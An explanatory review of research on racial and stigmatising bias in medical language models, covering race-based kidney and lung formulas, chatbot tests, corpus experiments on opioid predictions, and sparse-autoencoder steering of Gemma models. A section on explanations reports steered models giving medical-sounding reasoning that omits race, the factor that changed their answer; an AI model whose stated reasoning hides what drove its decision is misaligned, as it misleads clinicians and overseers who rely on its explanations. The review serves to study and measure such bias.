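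Another approach is to test copies of a model saved at different stages of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) did this with a version of OLMo 2 that has about 1 billion weights. It used CrowS-Pairs, a general test that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The overall score rose from 0.46 before training to 0.55 after 10,000 steps and 0.59 after 66,200. The score for race rose less overall, from 0.53 before training to 0.62 after 40,000 steps, before falling to 0.57 after 66,200.

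Even before training, the model scored only 0.21 on religion, so differences in the length or wording of the test sentences must affect the scores. Only the changes during training are evidence of what the model learned.

Pythia would suit a medical version of this test because EleutherAI has published saved copies of the model from throughout its training, along with the text it was trained on. Researchers could run Chen's templates on each copy, correct for how common each group's name is, and see when an association between a group and a disease appeared. They could then train another small model without particular passages to find out whether those passages caused the association.

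## Medical literature as training text

Medical journals have published false claims about race, and addiction researchers used terms such as "substance abuser" for decades, even though reviewers and editors check papers before publication. Archives keep those papers alongside the ones that correct them, and a model trained on an archive learns from both.

### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so they usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The first widely used formula, from 1999, gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same test results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the reason the formula's creators gave: "on average,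 black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Race remained in the formula through revisions in 2000, 2006, 2009 and 2012.

The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's estimate of kidney function by 1.159, which made diseased kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients generally start to build up time on the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. The race adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to wait until the disease got worse to start building up time.

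The race adjustment for lung capacity is much older. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who found lower lung capacity in enslaved people and took this as proof that they were suited to slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and White men without accounting for their living conditions. Manufacturers later built a version of that figure into spirometers, the devices that measure lung capacity.

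Suppose a clinic investigates anyone whose lung capacity is below 80% of the predicted value. A man who breathes out 3 litres when the formula predicts 4 is at 75%, so the clinic investigates. If the formula lowers its prediction by 13% because he is Black, he is at 86% and the clinic sends him home.

Kidney specialists had begun to drop race from their formula for kidney function by 2021, and two leading respiratory societies endorsed a race-neutral formula for lung function in 2023. Horsfall and colleagues warn that removing race can also do harm. In one study of hypothetical cases, the new lung formula would have cut surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%, because their lungs would have looked too weak for an operation.

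The archives still hold more than 20 years of papers that used the old kidney formula. Papers that reject the claim about muscle mass often repeat it, as *A Single-Center Assessment* does. Pre-training trains a model to predict the claim in both kinds of paper. The model can learn from the surrounding text that doctors have abandoned the claim, but only if enough of the corpus makes that clear.

### Chatbots that repeated the old claims

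*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions, each asked five times. Two doctors checked every answer. All four chatbots repeated discredited claims about race in at least some answers.

Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, even when the question did not mention it, and sometimes justified this with an old claim about muscle mass. All four chatbots left race out when asked how to calculate lung capacity, but included it when the question was about a Black man or woman. All four also described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness, though they rejected a notorious claim about brain size. On pain thresholds, GPT-4 was right every time, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference.

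Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models learned outdated claims from the internet and textbooks, and that human feedback later corrected the most sensitive ones. They add that nobody outside the companies can know whether this happened. The kidney answers are still among the better evidence that the models learned from medical writing, because the formula and its justification are too specialised to have come from ordinary conversation. But the chatbots could have learned them from a hospital website or an encyclopedia as easily as from a journal.

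Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly race affected estimates of kidney function by three models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients, asked each model to estimate every patient's kidney function, and fitted the standard formula to the answers. A race factor of 1 in the fitted formula would mean that race made no difference.

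| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the race factor in the 2009 formula, although it did not calculate the formula correctly. Its average estimate was 111.7, compared with 97.4 from the formula. Han and colleagues suggest that Claude may have had a stronger racial bias than the formula. Claude may instead have learned the four-variable formula used before 2009, which had a race factor of about 1.21. Gemini made almost no adjustment for race. All three companies probably trained on much of the same public medical text, so differences in later training may explain why the models differed.

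The lung results show that a model's estimates may not follow a rule given in its own answers. In tests by Omiye's team, GPT-4 gave normal values as 10–15% lower for Black men and women, which would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 litres. In Han's experiment, its estimates of one standard measure of lung capacity were 0.162 litres lower for Black women and only 0.013 litres lower for Black men.

Later tests suggest progress on these particular claims. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put Omiye's questions to two Google models adapted for medicine. The newer one, Med-PaLM 2, gave sound answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, though the researchers still found some of the errors that Omiye's team had reported. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* tests whether models can recognise harmful race-based reasoning in a medical answer, though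 a model that recognises such reasoning may still use it. The lab marks the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too high for it to tell them apart.

### "Addict", "alcoholic" and "abuse"

Calling someone "a substance abuser" instead of a person "having a substance use disorder" affects whether clinicians and the public blame that person for the condition, according to the Recovery Research Institute. But "substance abuse" was an official diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual until 2013, so researchers who studied it had to use the word. Two US agencies that fund addiction research still have "abuse" in their names: the National Institute on Drug Abuse and its counterpart for alcohol, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism. A paper that otherwise avoids the word may therefore print it when thanking its funder.

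Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use such terms and published the results in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine* as *Stigmatizing Language in Large Language Models for Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders*. Fourteen models answered 60 questions about alcohol use disorder, alcohol-related liver disease and substance use disorder. Doctors checked the answers against the two agencies' language guidelines and found that 35.4% contained stigmatising language. The researchers' hospital system, Mass General Brigham, describes the study in *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*.

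The researchers also tried prompts designed to prevent stigmatising language, and the share of answers containing it fell to 6.3%. *Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025) describes the change to the prompts as a simple instruction to avoid certain words. Mass General Brigham reports an 88% reduction in the likelihood of stigmatising language, but that figure is the fall in the odds, from 0.548 to 0.067. The share of answers containing it fell by 82%.

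The 35.4% figure counts mild terms as well as harsh ones, because Mass General Brigham's list of terms to avoid includes "habit" and "alcoholism" as well as "junkie". As with "abuse" in hospital notes, a high count may therefore reflect dated vocabulary more than hostility. Longer answers were more likely to contain a stigmatising term, partly because they contain more words.

Some of the stigmatising terms in models' answers came from users' questions. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (2026) notes that the models in Wang's study used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the user had done so. Such repetition is little evidence of what a model learned in training. The review also cites a study by Hackl in which models often used respectful terms for people with depression or anxiety, but did so far less reliably for people with addiction and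 sometimes introduced stigmatising terms unprompted. Training text is a more likely source of these unprompted terms.

Mass General Brigham attributes the problem to the everyday language that models learn from, but medical papers are an equally plausible source of "alcoholism". The study did not examine any training text. The success of the prompt also does not show that the models' assumptions changed, because a model that has stopped writing "addict" could still infer drug use from the electrician's beer.

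### Nine models and three corpora

To measure how medical papers affect a model, researchers have to train similar models on different text. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues did this in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They work for M42, the Abu Dhabi company that developed Med42, one of the models in Sakib's experiment. They trained nine small models, one for each combination of three designs (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) and three corpora. Each model made a single pass through about 89 billion tokens.

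One corpus was HC4, which the team assembled from scientific and medical publications. Full papers from two large research databases make up about 84% of it, and abstracts another 8%. Most of the rest comes from open-access journals and preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). The sources include no hospital notes. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do now, make up only about one token in 3,000. The team kept only papers licensed for commercial use. Such licences are more common on recent papers, so HC4 probably contains fewer outdated claims than a complete medical library would.

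The other two corpora were SlimPajama, the cleaned version of RedPajama, and FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. Both contain general web text. The team cut both to the size of HC4 so that no model had the advantage of training on more text.

The test used medical exam questions about patients in pain. The researchers cut each question off after the sentence that mentioned pain and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They made versions that gave the patient's ethnicity, such as "a 39-year-old asian woman", and a control version that did not. They did the same for age and gender. They then calculated the probability each model gave to the names of nine opioids and ten other painkillers, rather than letting the models write an answer.

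### The Net Bias Prescription Score

For each drug, Maslenkova and colleagues divided its probability in the version of a case that named a group by its probability in the control version. A ratio above 1 means that naming the group made the drug more likely. They took the median ratio across all the cases (72 cases for ethnicity) and used a statistical test to check whether the shift was consistent. Because they ran so many tests, they set a strict threshold for significance. For opioids and ethnicity, they divided the usual 5% by 63, the number of combinations of nine drugs and seven groups.

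The Net Bias Prescription Score is the number of drugs that became significantly more likely (*M*_over) minus the number that became significantly less likely (*M*_under). For opioids, it ranges from −9 to +9.

An invented count shows how it works. Suppose a model's probabilities change like this when the patient is described as left-handed, and every change is significant:

| Opioids | Probability of each, control | Probability of each, "left-handed" |
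|---|---|---|
| Five drugs | 1% | 1.03% |
| Two drugs | 4% | 2% |
| Two drugs | 1% | 1% |
| Total for all nine | 15% | 11.15% |

The score is 5 − 2, or +3, which would count as overprescription in the paper. But the score only counts drugs and ignores the size of each change. The five increases are tiny and the two decreases are large, so the model has become less likely to name an opioid.

### Opioids by ethnicity, age and gender

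The table gives the net opioid scores for four groups of patients, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Patients | Design | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| | Llama-3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| | Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |
| White | GPT-2 | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| | Llama-3 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| | Mistral | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Children | GPT-2 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
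| | Llama-3 | +5 | +2 | −4 |
| | Mistral | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Elderly | GPT-2 | −2 | +3 | +4 |
| | Llama-3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mistral | −2 | +5 | +1 |

The effect of the corpus is clearest for age. All three HC4 models made opioids less likely for elderly patients, and none of the six web models did. The HC4 models therefore had the three lowest scores for elderly patients, and they also had the three highest for children. If the corpus made no difference, each pattern would occur once in 84 times. The experiment covered thirteen groups, so one such pattern could be luck, but two are less likely to be.

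Ethnicity gives some support too. For Asian patients, no HC4 model had a negative score and no web model had a positive one.

For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, however, the model's design mattered more than the corpus. GPT-2's score was negative and Llama-3's was high and positive, whichever corpus they were trained on. Mistral's score was positive after training on HC4 and negative after training on either web corpus.

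Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that clinicians in the United States give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients. A model that learned this pattern from medical papers should give opioids a higher probability for White patients than for Black patients. Of the HC4 models, which were all trained on the same 89 billion tokens, only GPT-2 had a higher score for White patients (+4, compared with +2 for Black patients). Llama-3 had a higher score for Black patients (+7, compared with +3 for White patients), and Mistral scored +1 for both.

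The scores showed no clear pattern by gender either. After training on HC4, GPT-2 and Llama-3 scored higher for men than for women, while Mistral scored higher for women. GPT-2 trained on SlimPajama scored +9, the highest possible score, for both. The control version ended with "They were prescribed", so the model may have been more likely to name a drug after "he" or "she" than after "they".

Some of these shifts are easier to justify medically than others. Doctors have medical reasons to be cautious with opioids in elderly patients, such as the risk of falls, and the HC4 models may have learned that caution from the papers. It is harder to find a medical reason for making opioids more likely for children.

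The team also had all nine models complete sentences from Wikipedia about real people, and used software to rate the tone of the results. The HC4 models generally wrote more neutrally about people of different ethnic groups than Wikipedia did, and showed no significant change in tone for men or women. Maslenkova and colleagues suggest that the HC4 corpus may be more balanced in tone. But the same models had some of the largest ethnic differences in the opioid test, so a neutral tone does not reliably predict how a model will treat patients.

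### How much the nine models can show

The models have between 124 million and 179 million weights. The Llama-70B model in Sakib's experiment is about 500 times as large as the small Llama-3 models. The researchers expect some of the sensitivity to a patient's group to fade in larger models, but they did not test this.

The small models were also very poor at prescribing. When the prompt described a man with worsening chest pain and nausea, the Llama-3 model trained on HC4 continued with an antibiotic, and the one trained on SlimPajama continued with a prescription for a heart-lung transplant. A shift in such a model's probabilities may reflect which words tend to appear together and have little to do with any judgement about pain.

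The opioid scores may not be specific to opioids. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the Llama-3 model trained on HC4 made all nine opioids more likely, but it did the same for nine of the ten other painkiller names. The model may have become more likely to continue the sentence with any drug name. GPT-2 trained on FineWeb made opioids less likely for six of the seven ethnic groups, including White patients. Adding any description might have made opioids less likely, and testing a neutral one such as "left-handed" would have shown whether it did.

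The scores could also change by an unknown amount if the team trained the same models again, because training starts from random weights. The paper averages three runs for the Llama-3 models' text prediction results, but it does not explain whether each run was a complete training. It reports no variation between runs for any opioid score. Some of the differences between designs could therefore be due to chance. That is less likely for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, because GPT-2 and Llama-3 each leaned in a consistent direction across all three corpora.

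The comparison between corpora has a smaller flaw, which is that their content wasn't the only thing that varied. The team built a separate tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for each corpus. HC4 also differs from web pages in style, and the test cases read more like medical papers than like most websites. The experiment shows that replacing the whole corpus changes a model's behaviour, but it can't show which papers, or which claims in them, were responsible.

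Even with these limits, this study is the closest of those described here to a controlled test of training text. Models trained on medical papers still showed differences between groups, though not the same ones, and some depended on the model's design. That fits *Cross-Care*, where further training on medical text had no consistent effect on how models ranked racial groups.

Tests of much larger models gave different results. Young and Matthews tested 17 such models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen, on six pain cases of their own and 50 that clinicians wrote for an earlier test called Q-Pain. Q-Pain had found differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. They also measured how often each model changed its answer when the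 prompt stayed the same.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was significant after correction for multiple tests, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less precise, because in a smaller study of four models the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

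Unlike Maslenkova's, these models had been further trained to follow instructions, so the newer result does not show that their pre-training text was free of bias. Pre-training may have left associations that the later training kept out of the answers, or the associations may never have been strong enough to affect a decision about pain.

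## Race and cocaine inside the Gemma models

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text, can reveal associations that do not show in its answers. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University examined the activations of two of Google's Gemma 2 models from 2024, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. In both models, a feature that was active on mentions of Black patients was also active on passages about cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. Neither is a medical model, which makes the result relevant to where such associations come from.

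### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the vector for every token. The numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because the same number may be high for several unrelated subjects. To explain this, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the common hypothesis that features overlap because the model represents more of them than the vector has numbers.

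A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to pull the features apart. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the ones that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2. They work in three steps:

1. The encoder takes the vector for one token and computes a value for each latent. The autoencoders in Ahsan and Wallace's study have about 16,000 latents.
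2. Any value below a threshold becomes zero, which leaves only a few latents active.
3. The decoder has a fixed direction for each latent, which is a list of numbers as long as the original vector. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to rebuild the vector.

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₀, where *x* is the original vector, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of active latents and *λ* is the penalty for each active latent. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the vector exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second because it needs one active latent instead of two. If the model uses that direction for French text, the latent will be active on French text.

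The latents have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents from the passages where it is most active. The website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of the latents, but they are based on general text. Ahsan and Wallace found that a latent described there as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements in discharge summaries. They therefore had Llama-3.1-70B write new descriptions based on clinical text.

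### The latent that best predicts race

To find latents connected with race, Ahsan and Wallace took one MIMIC-III discharge summary for each adult patient in their sample, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White. For each summary, they recorded each latent's highest value at the model's middle layer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each latent a weight, to predict the patient's race from these values. In both models, the latent with the largest weight was active on "Black" and "African-American". This latent alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

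Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the researchers argue that the task involved more than spotting racial terms. That is likely, but the AUC doesn't prove it. Among Black and White patients in MIMIC-III, about 10% are Black. If the sample had the same proportions and every mention of race was about a Black patient, 44% of Black patients' summaries would contain a racial term. A latent that activated only on racial terms would then have an AUC of 0.72.

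That is an extreme case. If clinicians mentioned race twice as often for Black patients as for White patients, roughly as Balderston's team found in other hospital notes, only about 8% of Black patients' summaries would contain a racial term. The AUC would be about 0.54, well below either model's, so the latents probably activated on other clues too.

The passages that most strongly activated the latents are more direct evidence. Some concerned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Others concerned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It was active on "African-American", but also on text about cocaine abuse in the distant past and about a patient who had been in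 jail for armed robbery.

These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the latent is active on the word "cocaine", or whether it is equally active on other drugs. A token's vector also includes information from earlier words. If a summary begins with "African-American man", the vector for "cocaine" several lines later may still encode the patient's race. The latent would then be active on "cocaine" because of his race, even if the model did not associate the drug with Black people. Testing the same sentence about cocaine in a note on a White patient would help separate these explanations.

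### Raising the latent's value

To test whether the latent affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace changed its value while the models were running, a technique called steering. They used 500 accounts of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They prompted the models to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No" on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then give their reasoning.

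The researchers raised the value of the Black latent by *α* × *z*_max, where *α* is the steering strength and *z*_max is the highest value of any latent for that input. They also ran the test with latents for White people.

| Result of steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "Yes" answers, Black latent | +51 points | +80 points |
| Change in share of "Yes" answers, white latent | −1 point | +9 points |
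| Outputs that called the patient Black, Black latent | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs that called the patient White, white latent | 80% | 100% |

The 51 and 80 points probably overestimate the effect of race because of how the researchers set the steering strength, *α*. They tried values from 0.01 to 5 on 100 other notes and scored each by dividing the share of "Yes" answers by the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B, so garbled text has high perplexity. The score therefore penalises strengths that garble the output, but it also favours strengths that produce more "Yes" answers.

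Invented numbers show what this does to the estimate:

| Steering strength | "Yes" answers (%) | Perplexity | "Yes" answers ÷ perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 16 | 5 |

A steering strength of 0.03 scores highest. Suppose the model answered "No" for every patient before steering, and writing "African-American" in the notes had the same effect as a strength of 0.01. Stating the patient's race would then add 20 points, but the reported increase would be 60. Choosing the strength on separate notes does not solve this, because a strength that produces many "Yes" answers on 100 notes will usually do so on 500 others.

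The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. If the researchers set the strength for the white latents in the same way as for the Black latents, even a search that favoured "Yes" answers found little effect. But the comparison is uneven, because the white latents came from later layers (19 and 31, compared with 12 and 20 for the Black latents), and a change in a later layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the answer. In the middle layers, Ahsan and Wallace found only latents that responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

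The Black latent also activates on mentions of gunshot wounds and trouble with the police, so raising it may have directly made the model treat the patient as violent, as well as Black. The paper's description of the experiment as changing only the patient's race is therefore too strong. In the 9B model, the share of "Yes" answers rose by 80 percentage points, but only 78% of the outputs called the patient Black, so at least a few patients received a "Yes" without that label. Writing "African-American" or "White" in the notes and asking the same question would better estimate the effect of race, but the paper does not report that test for belligerence.

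### Explanations that omit race

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' written reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In their example from the 2B model, the unsteered answer was "No", with no race given. After steering, the model labelled the patient African American and answered "Yes". Its explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, so a clinician reading it would see an apparently medical judgement.

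The researchers call this unfaithful chain-of-thought, meaning reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer. However, the prompt asked for the answer first, so the model wrote its explanation after answering "Yes" or "No". The result may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering. The change was also artificial, since the patient's note stayed the same.

Even so, anyone who checks a model by reading its explanations could miss the influence of race. The models had just stated the patient's race, and steering a latent connected with race had changed many of their answers, but none of their explanations mentioned race. Comparing a model's answers to two notes that differ only in the patient's race can reveal an effect that the explanations omit.

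### Invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse

Ahsan and Wallace also had the models invent patients, as Zack's team had done with GPT-4. They chose conditions on which the Black latent was strongly active and generated 500 vignettes for each. In the prompt, they required the model to give the patient's race. For cocaine, they requested a patient with a "history of cocaine abuse", because the models mostly refused to write about someone currently using the drug.

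They then tried two ways of reducing the share of Black patients. One was an extra instruction to avoid demographics that solely reflected stereotypes or stigma. The other was ablation, which sets the latent to zero before the decoder rebuilds the vector.

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Model | Original prompt | Extra instruction | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
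| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction for all three conditions, but it may not have removed the stereotype about cocaine. The latent is active on the words "Black" and "African-American", so setting it to zero could make the model less likely to describe any patient as Black. For sickle cell disease, where most of the invented patients should be Black, this could make the vignettes less accurate.

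The paper also gives no figure for a condition without a racial stereotype, such as a broken wrist. If the 2B model described 80% of patients with broken wrists as Black, cocaine would account for little of the 88%. The model might then tend to describe patients as Black whenever a prompt asks for race, perhaps because writers often don't mention race when a person is white.

Whatever the reason, 88% is far from the real figure. The US government agency SAMHSA surveys people aged 12 and over about drug use every year. Its 2024 results give these rates for cocaine, including crack:

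| Cocaine use | White people | Black people | Black people as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | 18.1% | 9.4% | 8% |
| In the past year | 1.5% | 1.3% | 11% |
| In the past month | 0.5% | 0.7% | 14% |

Among people aged 18 to 25, White people were almost four times as likely as Black people to have used cocaine in the past year (3.1% compared with 0.8%). The total number of past-year users barely changed in 2025, at 4.2 million, according to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*.

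But the prompt asked about abuse, and most people who have used cocaine have never had a disorder. In 2002 and 2003, 1.1% of Black people met the criteria for cocaine abuse or dependence in the past year, compared with 0.9% of all men and 0.4% of all women, according to *Cocaine Use* (2005), an NSDUH Report. These rates imply that about a fifth of people with the disorder were Black. The racial difference is larger for crack. In 2022, 0.9% of Black people and 0.3% of White people had used crack in the past year, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Prevalence of Current Cocaine Use in the US*. Those rates would make roughly a third of crack users Black.

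The survey relies on people's own answers and leaves out people in prison, so it probably misses some heavy users. The true share could be somewhat higher than the survey's estimate, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 88%. Even the 46% left after ablation is higher than all of these estimates.

### Ablation on real notes

An invented patient has no medical history to contradict the model's associations, so Ahsan and Wallace repeated the test with real notes from MIMIC-IV and with Q-Pain, the set of invented pain cases that Young and Matthews also used. They made two versions of each text, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and asked a question that the model had to answer "Yes" or "No".

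For each version, the score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". The racial gap is the Black patient's score minus the White patient's. A positive gap means the model leaned further towards "Yes" when the patient was Black.

| Question | Model | Number of pairs | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of cocaine abuse? | 2B | 437 | 0.15 |
| At risk of gestational hypertension? | 2B | 229 | 0.18 |
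| Offer pain medication? | 2B | 100 | 0.17 |
| At risk of uterine fibroids? | 9B | 223 | 0.51 |
| Offer pain medication? | 9B | 100 | −0.20 |

All five gaps were statistically significant, but most were small. If a model gave "Yes" and "No" equal probability for a White patient, a gap of 0.15 would raise the probability of "Yes" for an otherwise identical Black patient from 50% to about 54%. A gap of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%. The 2B model leaned towards treating Black patients' pain, while the 9B model leaned towards treating White patients' pain. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed.

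Every note in the cocaine test contained the word "cocaine". The researchers removed notes with the phrase "cocaine abuse", but notes that recorded "cocaine use" could remain, so "yes" may have been the right answer for many patients. The study has no correct labels, so unlike Sakib's experiment, it can't count false reports of drug use. Race should still not have changed the answer, because the question was about what the individual's note contained.

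On the real notes, the researchers ablated every latent they could connect with race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. This hardly affected the answers, changing the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 0.8% for cocaine and by at most 2.9% for any task. Ablating race latents in five layers at once was no more effective.

Those percentages are a poor measure of success, because a perfect remedy might remove the gap between Black and White patients while barely changing the average answer. Ablation reduced that gap by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of its original size, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a sixth. It had no effect on the gap in the other three tests.

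Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better here, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine, the instruction over-corrected, and the model became more inclined to answer "Yes" for White patients than for Black patients. A hospital that added such an instruction to its prompts would need to check its effect on each task separately.

### Where models store gender and race

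Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when the model reads a complex note, its representation of race is more spread out and is mixed with medical concepts, so removing a few latents leaves most of the information in place. An earlier study of a different model, Ai2's OLMo-7B-Instruct, gives this some support. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, they copied the activation for "Male" in "The patient is Male" into a prompt that asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis.

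The gender of the model's patients was easy to change. Without patching, 94% of those with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis were women, compared with about 76% and 64% of real US patients. When the researchers patched a single middle layer and at least doubled the strength of the copied activation, every patient became male. An activation taken from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect. It also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing.

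Race was harder to change, and the result depended on the layer. Before patching, 74% of the model's hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with 21% of real US cases. Patching layer 4 alone could make 98% of them Hispanic, while patching layer 19 alone made only 1% Hispanic. Patching layer 19 together with its two neighbours raised this to 98%. Even with the best settings, patching made only 61% of the hepatitis B patients and 70% of the sarcoidosis patients White, while every other target group reached at least 88%.

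Ahsan and colleagues also used patching on 1,000 hospital accounts of women with anxiety, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" rather than "male". Patching in "Black" rather than "White" made a difference of 8.25 points.

When the researchers wrote the patient's group in the prompt instead of patching activations, the gender gap was almost the same, at 3.6 points, but the racial gap was only 4.3. The patched activations were at double strength, which may have exaggerated the effect of race. The comparison is uncertain because the racial gap varied widely across the four patching prompts and the researchers tested only one wording of the written version. Still, it is another reason not to read the Gemma steering results as the effect of stating a patient's race.

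### Does the latent come from pre-training?

MIMIC's terms of use should have kept its notes out of Gemma's training data, so the Boston records are an unlikely source of the association. The way Google DeepMind built the autoencoders also suggests that the association came from pre-training. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of them on the base Gemma 2 models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, using text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pre-training data. Ahsan and Wallace then applied these autoencoders to the instruction-following versions. The latent's direction therefore existed before anyone gave the models a hospital note, and fine-tuning on clinical text did not create it.

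The hospital notes determined which of about 16,000 latents the researchers examined, because their probe favoured latents that separated Black patients from White patients in Boston. If clinicians there mentioned cocaine more often in Black patients' notes, a latent active on both "African-American" and "cocaine" would separate the groups better than one active only on racial terms. Such clues would help the probe because race was stated in only 4.3% of summaries.

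The selection could therefore make the association look more typical of the model than it is. The 2B model has another latent for the term "African-American" and one for "African" as a description of ethnicity. The paper doesn't report whether either is active on cocaine or gunshot wounds. If neither is, the model can represent Black patients without those subjects, and the probe selected a latent that includes them.

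A better test would choose the latent using ordinary web text, then run it on hospital notes. It should also compare cocaine with other drugs, such as methamphetamine, which 6.8% of White people and 1.3% of Black people had ever used, according to SAMHSA's 2024 survey. A latent that was just as active on methamphetamine might represent drug use or hardship in general, while one active only on cocaine would suggest a more specific racial stereotype.

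The vignettes are better evidence of an association in the general model, because the 88% figure came from a short prompt with no hospital note in it. However, the vignettes were written by instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning could have strengthened or weakened the association. Running the same prompt on the base models, and adding conditions with no racial stereotype, would help to show how much of the association was there after pre-training.

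Even a clear result from the base models would not show which text caused the association. News stories and emergency notes both often mention prison, gunshot wounds and the police, and Gao's team found "criminal" among the words most strongly associated with Black people in The Pile. Google has not published Gemma's training text, so outsiders would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo, to trace the association to particular documents. They could still check whether it persists in later Gemma models by using Google's newer set of tools, Gemma Scope 2. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*.

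## How 2026 models respond to stigmatising notes

The Gemma experiments changed a model's activations, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the patient's note. They gave nine models a neutral note and versions of it with up to 21 stigmatising changes, and asked how to treat the same patient each time. All nine leaned towards less treatment after the stigmatising versions. Hospitals that let models read real records have reason to worry. It is much less clear that the models learned a prejudice from their training text, because the stigmatising versions often differ from the neutral note in fact as well as in tone.

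### Four patients and 21 changes

Most of the nine models came out between December 2025 and March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 were slightly older. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or, where they could not, set it to the minimum.

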